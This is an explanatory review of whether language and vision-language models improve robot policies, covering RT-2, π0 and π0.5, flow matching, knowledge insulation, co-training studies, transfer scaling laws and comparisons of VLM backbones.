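# Does progress in robotics transfer to or from language models?

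## What transfer between robotics and language models means

Robotics and language modelling developed separately for decades but now share many of their parts. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. When trained at a large enough scale, it can also translate, answer questions and write software. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images as well as text and answers in text, as most leading language models now do. A robot policy is the program or network that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into its next movement. In 2023, Google combined the two in a single network, RT-2, by training a vision-language model to output the movements of a robot arm. In 2026 researchers put general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in direct control of robots.

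Progress in one field might well bring progress in the other, and it could do so in several unrelated ways. But the two fields could also advance at the same time without helping each other.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

The internet has a lot of text but almost no recordings of robot movements. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and commands. For RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and its workers steered the robots through more than 130,000 attempts at household tasks over 17 months, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

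Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded a much smaller dataset of 225 demonstrations of one task, using an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. Each demonstration lasts about 17 seconds at 30 frames per second, or about 500 time steps. Each time step pairs two camera images and six joint positions with the movement the operator commanded.

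Training on such pairs is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. The network receives the images, often with a written instruction, and predicts a movement. The training algorithm compares that prediction with what the operator did, adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. A well-known weakness of this method is that errors compound, because a small mistake puts the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, which makes the next prediction worse.

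More demonstrations help, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, reports that complex behaviours take hundreds to thousands of them. Each demonstration is also specific to one embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and grippers. The main promise of language models for robotics is that they might reduce the number of demonstrations a policy needs.

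### Five channels

The most direct channel is reused weights. Engineers take an existing vision-language model (VLM), attach a part that produces motor commands, and train all or some of the combined model further on demonstrations. The VLM is called the backbone of the resulting policy. They hope that a network that can already tell a mug from a bowl and parse "put the mug on the shelf" will need the demonstrations only to learn the movement. These backbones tend to be small. The blogger ameliakmichael cites a 3-billion-parameter open model in Physical Intelligence's π0 policy and a 7-billion-parameter one in Figure's Helix.

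A language model can also serve as a component of the robot, with its weights unchanged. It may split "clean the kitchen" into steps for a smaller policy to carry out, write a control program, or specify the movements itself. Swapping in a newer language model can then improve the robot immediately.

Engineering labour is a different kind of transfer, in which a language model writes the training code or builds a simulated world for the robot to practise in. The resulting policy may contain no language model.

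Transfer can also mean that one field borrows only ideas from the other, such as training on broad data before a narrow task, or reasoning step by step. π0.5, the successor to π0, breaks a goal into smaller actions before it moves. Understanding AI notes that the model's developer, Physical Intelligence, compares this to a language model's chain of thought.

In the remaining channel, from robotics to language models, robot data is used to train the models. The Robo2VLM dataset contains 667,000 questions and answers made from 176,000 real robot trajectories. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on this dataset and raised the model's score on the dataset's own test questions by 60%. That result doesn't show whether such training improves a language model at anything else.

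Language models can help robotics a lot in one way and very little in another. ameliakmichael argues that robotics is only weakly coupled to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because small vision-language models already parse commands and recognise objects well enough. In the same post, ameliakmichael accepts that a future frontier model might speed up robotics a lot by building far more realistic simulations. These claims are consistent because the first is about reusing a model's weights in robots, while the second is about using a model to do engineering work.

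### Improving together without transfer

Robots and language models could also improve together because something else drives both, most obviously cheaper computing. In a meta-analysis of 327 papers, cited in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Sartor and Thompson found that robots tend to improve along a power law as their training data, models and computing grow. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by a fixed factor. Language models also follow power laws. Cheaper computing would then improve both at the same time, even if roboticists had never used language models.

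Testing for transfer takes an experiment that removes the language model's contribution, holds the compute and robot data fixed, and checks whether the robot performs worse. The experiment is needed because robotics and language models could both improve over the same period without either helping the other.

The two explanations can also overlap. Cheap compute may make it possible to train a better language model, which then makes a better backbone for a robot. In that case, compute is the original cause, and it improves robots through transfer. The difference between the explanations matters most to a forecaster when language models and compute stop improving together. For example, a new training idea might improve language models while compute stays the same. Transfer would then be a reason to expect better robots, but a common cause would not.

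### Measuring the gain

The standard experiment for reused weights is to train the same network twice on the same demonstrations, once starting from the pretrained weights and once from random ones ("from scratch"). The gain is the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Alibaba's Qwen family. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real recordings, the pretrained version succeeded 48.0% of the time and the from-scratch version 15.75%. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer Qwen model. The pretrained version succeeded 92.4% of the time on long tabletop tasks, compared with 66.6% from scratch, and 49.5% of the time on household tasks for a simulated humanoid, compared with 20.3%. These effects are large and clear, but all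 the tests were simulated.

A gain in percentage points depends heavily on how much robot data both policies receive. Cowling compared π0.5 with ACT, a policy that learns the task from scratch apart from a pretrained image encoder, on the green-ball task with a physical arm:

| Demonstrations | π0.5, pretrained: successes | ACT, from scratch: successes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| 25 | 28 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
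| 50 | 27 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| 100 | 30 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| 200 | 29 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The pretrained policy is far ahead with 12 or 25 demonstrations but has no measurable advantage with 100 or 200. An experiment that tested only one of these amounts could find a large benefit from pretraining or no measurable benefit, depending on which amount it used.

However, this experiment compares two practical recipes and does not cleanly measure transfer from language. The policies differ in design, and Cowling tested them on different days in different light. Cowling also kept the number of training steps the same as the data grew, so the flat stretch for π0.5 may partly reflect too little training. π0.5 had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, so its head start does not come entirely from text and images. The choice of recipe can even hide transfer altogether. When Cowling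 fine-tuned π0.5 with a method that changes under 0.1% of its weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

### Effective data transferred

An alternative is to express the benefit in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much more data a from-scratch model would need to match a pretrained one of the same size. They trained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models that had learned from Python alone. Three quantities describe the result:

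- D_F is the fine-tuning data, the amount of Python the pretrained model received.
- D_E is the total effective data, the amount of Python a from-scratch model needs for the same performance.
- D_T is the effective data transferred, the difference between them, so that D_E = D_F + D_T.

The ratio D_E / D_F is the data multiplier. In one of their cases, a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, the pretraining was worth roughly a thousand times the Python it had. Where fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple law fitted the measurements, with N for the number of parameters:

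D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

For English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Because α is small, ten times more Python raises the transferred data only about 1.5-fold, so the multiplier falls by a factor of six or seven. Pretraining therefore helps most when data is scarcest, as it did on Cowling's arm. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better if trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that the pretrained weights no longer adapt well to the new data.

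Hernandez and colleagues' definition of transfer is safer to apply to robots than their numbers are. They measured prediction error on text, which falls smoothly, whereas a robot either gets the ball into the basket or fails. They also tested transfer only to Python.

Suppose a pretrained policy reaches 60% success with 1,000 demonstrations, and the same network trained from scratch needs 4,000. Then D_F is 1,000, D_E is 4,000, D_T is 3,000 and the multiplier is 4. If each demonstration takes two minutes to record, pretraining saves the operator 100 hours. The same benefit can also be measured as a gain in success rate. If the network trained from scratch reaches 35% with 1,000 demonstrations, the gain is 25 percentage points.

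That result would show that pretraining helps on this task at this level of success, but the multiplier at 90% success could be quite different. It also wouldn't show what in the pretraining caused the improvement. For instance, the TRI LBM Team found that their pretrained policies matched single-task policies in simulation with under 30% of the task data, a multiplier above 3. But their pretraining consisted of about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, so the transfer was from robots to robots.

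The invented figures of 4,000 and 1,000 demonstrations also don't show whether an even better pretrained model would reduce the number further. With next year's backbone, the policy might need 500 demonstrations to reach 60%, or the same 1,000, or 1,300 if the new model happens to suit robots less well.

### Average and marginal gain

Average gain is how much better a robot policy performs with a pretrained model than without one. Marginal gain is how much the policy improves when a good pretrained model is replaced with a better one. Most of the striking evidence for transfer concerns average gain. Forecasters mostly need marginal gain, because robotics already has VLMs and the open question is how much the next improvement will add. The coupling between the fields, meaning how much a gain in one changes the expected gain in the other, is a marginal quantity.

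Starting from a vision-language model (VLM) can improve a robot policy even when training that VLM further on robot-related questions does not reliably help. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, policies built on a VLM scored about 22 to 29 points higher than policies trained from scratch, depending on the benchmark and on the part that produced the movements. They then trained the VLM further on seven kinds of robot-related questions, such as locating objects or planning steps. Policies built on the retrained VLMs ranged from 4 points better to 8 points worse than those built on the unmodified VLM.

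Marginal gain can also be large. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared backbones of 2 billion and 552 billion parameters under the same training set-up. On one set of simulated tasks, the large backbone reached 87.8% with 10 demonstrations per task and the small one reached 85.6% with 50, a data multiplier of about 5 between two pretrained models. The large backbone's lead shrank from 38 points with 5 demonstrations per task to about 10 points with 50, so marginal gain, like average gain, depends on the amount of robot data.

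However, a better starting point for a robot policy does not always come from a better language model. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) found that π0 needs two to five times as many demonstrations as π0.5 to reach the same success. Both policies contain the same VLM, so a newer VLM cannot explain the difference. They differ mainly in their later training on robot and other data.

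The gain from pretraining may also have a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap" as the most that pretraining could contribute to a task, even with unlimited pretraining data. Close to that limit, the average gain from pretraining stays large, but the marginal gain from more of it approaches zero. A robot policy could then collapse without its VLM even if a newer VLM would barely improve it.

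## How a vision-language model becomes a robot policy

To control a robot, a vision-language model (VLM) has to output movements instead of text. Engineers train it further on robot demonstrations to do this, and they call the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). RT-2, π0 and π0.5 are VLAs that differ mainly in how they produce movements, which affects how much of the VLM's knowledge they keep after the training.

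### From camera image to movement

Suppose the instruction is "put the mug on the shelf". An image encoder cuts each camera image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The model can receive the robot's joint angles as numbers written in text or through a small added layer.

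All these vectors pass through the backbone, a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a vector draw information from the others, so the vector for "mug" can pick up information from the patches that show a mug. The last layer outputs an internal representation of the scene and the instruction together. This representation is learned, and it depends on the backbone's weights, which training on web images and text has already adjusted to associate the word "mug" with the look of a mug. Any transfer through shared weights has to happen in the backbone.

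The rest of the policy turns the representation into movement. Most recent policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and then observe the scene again. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) used chunks of 50 time steps in policies built on π0.

### Movements written as text

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) wrote each movement as a string of eight whole numbers, so the VLM could produce it like any other text, with no new parts added to the model. The first number indicates whether to end the task. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens.

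A position is continuous, so it has to be rounded to fit this format. RT-2 divides the range of each coordinate into 256 equal bins and records the bin number. Suppose the gripper can move between 10 cm backward and 10 cm forward in one step (an invented range). Each bin is then 20/256 cm wide, or about 0.78 mm. A movement of 3 cm forward is 13 cm above the bottom of the range, and 13 divided by 20/256 is 166.4, so it falls in bin 166, counting from zero. To move the robot, the software converts 166 to the middle of that bin, which is about 3.008 cm. The rounding error is less than 0.1 mm here and never more than 0.4 mm.

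Each time step of a demonstration then becomes a question and an answer. The question contains the camera image and asks what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the string of numbers. The model learns to predict the next token, as it does with text. Brohan and colleagues asked a version of RT-2 which object in view might help to hammer in a nail. It answered "Rocks" and then gave the action as 1 129 138 122 132 135 106 127.

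The drawback is speed, because the model generates its tokens one after another. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cluster of cloud computers and produced one to three movements per second. Chunks take even longer, since fifty time steps with seven numbers each would require 350 tokens. A compression method called FAST greatly reduces the number of tokens, but Driess and colleagues report that the π0-FAST policy, which uses it, still needs about 750 milliseconds on a good desktop graphics card to plan one second of movement.

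### What RT-2 showed

RT-2 was the first prominent demonstration that knowledge from the web could reach a robot's movements through the weights. Brohan and colleagues built it from two Google VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. The main comparison was with RT-1, an earlier policy that learned from the same robot demonstrations but did not start from a VLM. The figures are success rates in per cent:

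| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) | RT-2, PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| Unseen backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| Unseen environments, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| Unseen environments, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of unseen tests | 32 | 62 | 62 |

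The VLM roughly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar tasks but made no difference on familiar ones. A small caveat is that PaLM-E's original training data included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, although these images were not paired with robot movements.

The larger problem is that RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, so RT-2 might have won simply by being bigger. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained PaLI-X in three ways. One network started from random weights. Another started from the VLM's weights and went through fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of data, in this case the robot demonstrations. The third method was co-training, which mixes the robot data with the VLM's original web data. For PaLI-X, robot data made up about half of the mixture. These are the average success rates on the unseen tests:

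| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Co-training on robot and web data | 44% | 63% |

At 5 billion parameters, the smaller size, the fine-tuned VLM scores 33 points higher than the same network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch is a weak baseline, though. RT-1, a much smaller network designed for robot control, also used no VLM and did far better, averaging 32%. The fine-tuned VLM beats RT-1 by only 10 points, so the VLM's contribution at this size is probably closer to 10 points than to 33.

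Co-training raised the large model's average success rate by 11 percentage points and the small model's by 2. It raised the small model's success rate on easy unseen objects from 24% to 60% but lowered it on hard unseen backgrounds from 50% to 29%. Brohan and colleagues think co-training helps because the model keeps training on its old data and so forgets less of it.

The researchers also gave instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or an apple to the number 3. The PaLI-X version succeeded 60% of the time, the PaLM-E version 40% and RT-1 17%. These results are hard to explain without transfer.

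These tests provide weaker evidence for finer conclusions. PaLM-E did better than PaLI-X on instructions involving arithmetic, 35% against 25%, and Brohan and colleagues attribute this to PaLM-E's stronger mathematical training. But the test had only four instructions with five attempts each, so the difference is seven successes against five.

RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. It failed at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping objects by a particular part such as the handle. When told to push a marker pen, a smaller version of RT-2 found the pen but let it roll off the table.

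### A separate network for movement

The alternative to writing numbers is to attach a second network that produces them directly. Any such added part is called an action head, and a large one is called an action expert. *π0* (2024) introduced an action expert that takes the backbone's representation as input and outputs a whole chunk at once. In the version that Driess and colleagues trained, the expert has 300 million parameters and the language part of the backbone has about 2 billion. Because the expert is small and doesn't write tokens one by one, π0 can control a robot about 10 times per second, compared with 1.3 for π0-FAST.

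The obvious training method, having such a network predict the operator's movement and penalising the squared error, fails when there are several good movements. If half of the operators steer left around a bottle and half steer right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a path between the two, which hits the bottle.

Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Let a be the chunk of movements from a demonstration and ω a chunk of random numbers of the same size. Training picks a value τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

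x_τ = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ, and the backbone's representation of the images and instruction, written o. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the real movement, which is a − ω. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ:

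L = E[ ‖ v(x_τ, τ, o) − (a − ω) ‖² ]

Driess and colleagues use ω − a as the target, which only reverses the sign.

In an example with a single coordinate, the operator moved 3 cm, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.25. The blend is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the network should predict 3 − (−1) = 4. If it does, following that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the path leads from 0 to 0.75 × 4 = 3, which matches the operator's movement.

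When the robot is running, the right movement is unknown, so the policy starts from fresh noise. It uses the network to predict a direction, moves the sample a small step that way, and repeats this a few times until τ = 1. Some noise samples become movements that go left around the bottle, others become movements that go right, and few end up in the middle. The movements are continuous, so they aren't rounded into bins.

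### Protecting the backbone

An action expert has a drawback that RT-2's method avoids. Its weights start out random, while the backbone's are already trained. Training adjusts both using a gradient, the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Early in training, the gradient reaches the backbone through the expert's random weights, so it can change the backbone in ways that have little to do with recognising a mug.

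Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, found that π0 has this problem. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. It often acts on the picture alone, regardless of the instruction. They also found, in support of the explanation, that a variant that reuses the backbone's own weights to produce movements, and adds very few new ones, followed instructions better than π0.

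Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but a policy with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts. A VLM that has never trained on robot data apparently doesn't represent what a robot needs to move precisely, so the backbone still has to be trained, but with a better signal.

Driess and colleagues' solution, "knowledge insulation", trains the backbone and the action expert on the same demonstrations but with separate losses. The backbone learns to predict the movements as FAST tokens, much as RT-2 did, and also trains on web data such as captions and questions about images. The action expert learns by flow matching. It uses the backbone's representation as input, but its gradient does not update the backbone.

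The two networks meet only in the attention layers, so the block goes there. The expert's output in such a layer is

E_a = P_ab × sg(V_b) + P_aa × V_a

where V_b and V_a are the information offered by the backbone and by the expert itself, and P_ab and P_aa are the weights that the expert gives to each. The function sg, for "stop gradient", leaves its input unchanged when the policy computes a movement, but it passes back a gradient of zero during training. (The same function covers the part of the backbone's output that goes into computing P_ab.) The expert and the FAST tokens also can't see each other, since either could otherwise copy the answer. Once the robot is running, the policy drops the tokens and uses only the fast expert.

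In an unfamiliar kitchen, where a robot had to open a drawer and put specified objects in it, the insulated policy did better than every alternative. The same policy without the gradient block had trouble following the instructions. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, and π0-FAST took twice as long to finish the job. The additional loss increases the compute for each training step by about 20%, but the policy learns fast enough that total training compute is still much lower.

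The gradient block matters less when the training mixture includes web data. On the table-clearing task, a policy trained with web data and no block also followed instructions well. So the block and the web data both protect the backbone, and each partly substitutes for the other.

These experiments are small, with 10 attempts per task for each policy, and the company was testing its own method. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with real robots, the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the two policies scored within about a point of each other. LIBERO's test tasks closely resemble its training tasks, and a better-preserved VLM seems to matter little on such tasks, as with RT-2.

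π0.5 came slightly earlier and protects its backbone by order of training. It first learns movements only as FAST tokens, and the action expert joins in a later stage. *π0.5* (2025) includes a test of what the web data contributes. Removing it made no statistically significant difference to average performance on household chores, but it hurt the policy when an instruction named an unfamiliar kind of object. Driess and colleagues found the same with a mobile robot that had to put unfamiliar objects into a drawer: web data was particularly important for picking the right one.

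### Which additional data help

The most thorough evidence on co-training comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Every policy started from the 3-billion-parameter VLM PaliGemma 2 and learned from 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot. The policies differed in what else they trained on.

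There were five kinds of added data:

- Images with questions and answers, mostly about where objects are and how they relate in space.
- Written descriptions of the robot's own movements, produced by a script or by GPT-5.
- 1,150 hours of demonstrations from other robots.
- Videos of people using their hands, either with descriptions by GPT-5 or with "latent actions", which are codes that a separate network learns for the motion between frames.
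- The target robot's movements as tokens, including FAST tokens.

Tests in simulation used 13 tasks from the training data and 8 new ones, such as picking out the red food. Each task also came in a version with different lighting, textures, colours and camera positions. The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot with reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects.

| Added data | Familiar tasks | Changed appearance | New tasks | Following instructions |
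|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers | no significant change | better | better | better |
| Descriptions of robot movements | no significant change | better | better | better |
| Other robots | no significant change | better | better | better |
| Human video with descriptions | no significant change | better | better | better |
| Human video as latent actions | no significant change | no lasting gain | better only with little robot data | not tested |
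| Movements as FAST tokens | no gain | no gain | worse | not tested |

Policies trained on all the helpful data together did best, succeeding at 72.6% of the new simulated tasks and completing 69.4% of the steps in the real instruction-following test. Lin, Arora and colleagues report these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over a policy trained only on data from the target robot, but they don't say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. The gain is substantial either way, since the policy trained only on the target robot's data would have succeeded at about 53% of the new simulated tasks if the improvement is relative, or about 36% if it is in percentage points.

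Some of the gain could have come from extra training time rather than the content of the data. Lin, Arora and colleagues checked this for latent actions and found that the benefit disappeared once the comparison policy also had plenty of data and computing power. Question-and-answer data helped even when the researchers mixed it into a single round of training, so an additional round can't explain the improvement.

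The three most useful additions were the question-and-answer data, GPT-5's descriptions of robot movements, and its descriptions of human movements. All three pair images with text. GPT-5's descriptions of robot movements also improved instruction-following and performance on new tasks more than scripted descriptions did. GPT-5's knowledge reached the policy through labels on training data, which is a kind of transfer from a frontier model that doesn't use its weights.

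The result for FAST tokens conflicts with knowledge insulation, which depends on them. Lin, Arora and colleagues suggest that the tokens might help with much more robot data, and adding the other robots' movements as tokens did help. The studies also used the tokens differently. In knowledge insulation, the backbone learns about movement only from the tokens, while in the Toyota policies the action head's gradient could also reach the backbone. Neither study tests which of these explains the disagreement.

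How much a policy benefits from its VLM can also depend heavily on how the action head reads the backbone. The longer February 2026 version of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* compares several designs with the same VLM and the same robot data. Toyota's own design compresses the backbone's output into one vector. A design modelled on π0.5, in which the action expert reads every layer, matched it on familiar tasks but did significantly worse on new tasks and when appearances changed. This design is a rival laboratory's reconstruction, so it may perform worse than π0.5 itself.

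### Which abilities pass through the weights

The evidence of transfer is strongest for recognising objects. RT-2 handled objects that were not in its robot data, and removing web data from π0.5's training hurt performance most on unfamiliar objects. The evidence is nearly as strong for following instructions, which improved when Driess and colleagues protected the backbone and when Lin, Arora and colleagues added text and images. Policies also perform better with new lighting and backgrounds. A VLM has all of these abilities before it is trained on robot data.

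None of this shows that VLMs help with movement itself. The best evidence that they might comes from the Toyota study, where the policy trained on all the helpful data then trained on 200 demonstrations of each of three difficult tasks, such as packing a bag or putting away dishes. It completed 90.2% of the steps, and it aligned bottle caps and grasped transparent cups that the other policies fumbled. But its training had included 1,150 hours of other robots' movements, which could explain the added precision without any help from language.

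There is also little evidence that reasoning transfers. RT-2's choice of a rock as a hammer is an anecdote. When Lin, Arora and colleagues had policies write out a description of the next movement before making it, they did no better than policies that had only trained on the same descriptions, and sometimes did worse. The tasks were short and had obvious goals, so reasoning could help little. A fair test would need tasks that a robot can't do without reasoning.

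It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from language. A VLM learns from images and text together, and no experiment here removed only the text. Brohan and colleagues tested two policies built on pretrained image encoders without a VLM, which averaged 10% and 12% on unseen tests. That suggests a pretrained image encoder isn't enough. However, both policies were also much worse than RT-1 on familiar tasks, at 63% and 45%, so they may have been poor policies in general.

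## Whether a better backbone makes a better robot policy

Starting from a vision-language model (VLM) clearly helps a robot policy, but starting from a stronger VLM may not help more. Comparisons of small open models have so far shown little reliable gain, though they mostly test a narrow case.

### Nine backbones with the same action head

The most thorough test is VLM4VLA, in which Zhang and colleagues turned nine open VLMs into robot policies using the same method. Six are general-purpose models from the Qwen family. Two are Google's PaliGemma models, which are well suited to further training on narrow tasks, and the ninth is Kosmos-2, an older model specialised for locating objects mentioned in text.

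Each policy receives one camera image and an instruction. Zhang and colleagues add one token to the input, and the backbone combines information from the image and the instruction into that token's vector. A small action head turns the vector into a chunk of movements. The new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and training adjusts the whole model. The researchers avoided flow matching because it made the results noisy. When they ran the same π0 policy repeatedly from the same starting position, its success rate could vary by 20 points in either direction.

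The policies were tested in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy trains in three versions of a tabletop scene, then carries out chains of five instructions in a fourth. Its score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain. In SimplerEnv, a policy trains on real recordings and attempts four simulated tasks 24 times each. In Libero-Long, it attempts ten long tasks 50 times each.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
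|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

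Zhang and colleagues then compared these scores with each VLM's general ability, measured as its average score on published tests of subjects such as diagrams, mathematics and video. The correlation was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for Libero-Long, so general ability predicted how well the robot did in only one of the three simulators.

The Calvin correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes mostly from the gap between the Qwen models, which all score about 3.9 to 4.1, and the other three, which score 3.1 to 3.5. Among the Qwen models, the smallest does best. The general-ability scores of the other three are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues took them from a few specialised tests and lowered them to reflect the models' narrower training.

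The two negative correlations are also weak evidence. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, so the true relationship could be moderately positive. Kosmos-2's surprising win over the 31-billion-parameter model was 58 successes to 43, in 96 attempts each. Its lead over Qwen3-VL 8B comes entirely from stacking cubes, which Kosmos-2 did in 7 of 24 attempts and no Qwen model did at all. On the other three tasks, Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 78% success and Kosmos-2 averaged 71%.

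The largest model is also a poor test of size because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters, here about 3 billion, for any one token. Among the other Qwen3-VL models, success on SimplerEnv did rise with size, from 49.0% to 56.3% to 58.3%. Judging by the table, a stronger VLM in this range is unlikely to bring a large, dependable gain, but noise in the results could easily obscure a modest one.

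The simple action head probably isn't what limits these policies. π0 adds a large action expert to PaliGemma 1. Under the same conditions, π0 and PaliGemma 1 with the simple head both scored 3.51 on Calvin, and π0 scored 5 points higher on SimplerEnv.

Removing the pretraining, however, sharply lowered scores on both Calvin and SimplerEnv. When the models started from random weights, the Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, from 4.06 to 1.77 for the 7B model, and from 3.51 to 1.13 for PaliGemma 1. On SimplerEnv, the 7B model lost 29 points and PaliGemma 1 lost 41. Starting from a pretrained VLM therefore helps a great deal on these benchmarks, even though any further gain from using a better VLM is hard to find.

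### Training on robot questions and freezing the image encoder

General tests may simply measure the wrong abilities. A robot has little use for mathematics, but it might benefit from a VLM that judges distances well. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training that target such skills, and then built policies on the results. All seven did slightly worse on Calvin than the unmodified VLM:

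| Backbone | Extra training before conversion | Change in Calvin score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Pointing at a described location | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Judging sizes and distances in rooms | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Spatial relations in robot recordings | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Questions about robot movements (Robo2VLM) | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Pointing, planning and tracing paths | −0.17 |
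| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Generating images, depth maps and object outlines | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | A mixture of robot-related and general questions | −0.08 |

The extra training did teach the skills; the model that practised pointing, for example, got about 20% better at it. The drops in robot performance are small and come from one simulator, so they are better evidence that the training didn't help than that it did harm.

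This seems to conflict with the Toyota study, where such questions helped, but the timing may explain the difference. VLM4VLA trained the model on the questions first, so later training on robot data alone could erase what the model had learned from them. The Toyota researchers also tried mixing the questions with the robot data.

Freezing the image encoder during robot training hurt performance far more. Qwen2.5-VL 3B completed 1.0 fewer tasks on Calvin and scored 24 points lower on SimplerEnv, while the 7B model completed 1.2 fewer tasks and scored 21 points lower. PaliGemma 1 dropped by 3.0 tasks and 42 points, which left it worse than the same network trained from scratch. The 7B model with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, yet it did much worse than a fully trained 3B model.

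Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, not language, is the bottleneck. However, word embeddings only give each token its starting vector. The layers that process the instruction could still change, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much those layers matter.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoder has to change because VLMs have seen few simulated images. They first trained Qwen3-VL 4B on real recordings to predict movements, written as FAST tokens. They then converted it into a policy with the encoder frozen and ran it on SimplerEnv. The policy succeeded 45.7% of the time if the first stage had been allowed to change the encoder, and 28.0% if it had not, which was about the same as with no first stage. The recordings contained no simulated images, so the encoder must have learned something else that was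 useful for control. This suggests that the image features a VLM uses to answer questions lack some of the detail needed to guide a gripper. A VLM could therefore become much better at answering questions without becoming a better starting point for a robot.

### Real robots, small encoders and model size

The same pattern appears on physical robots. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, compared three backbones while developing a commercial robot model:

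| Backbone | Size of whole policy (billions of parameters) | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.5 | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.5 | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The policies built on the two newer and larger backbones never folded a shirt. Ye and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the policies also used different image resolutions and the Gemma 4 policy cleared the desk under easier conditions. The researchers typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per task.

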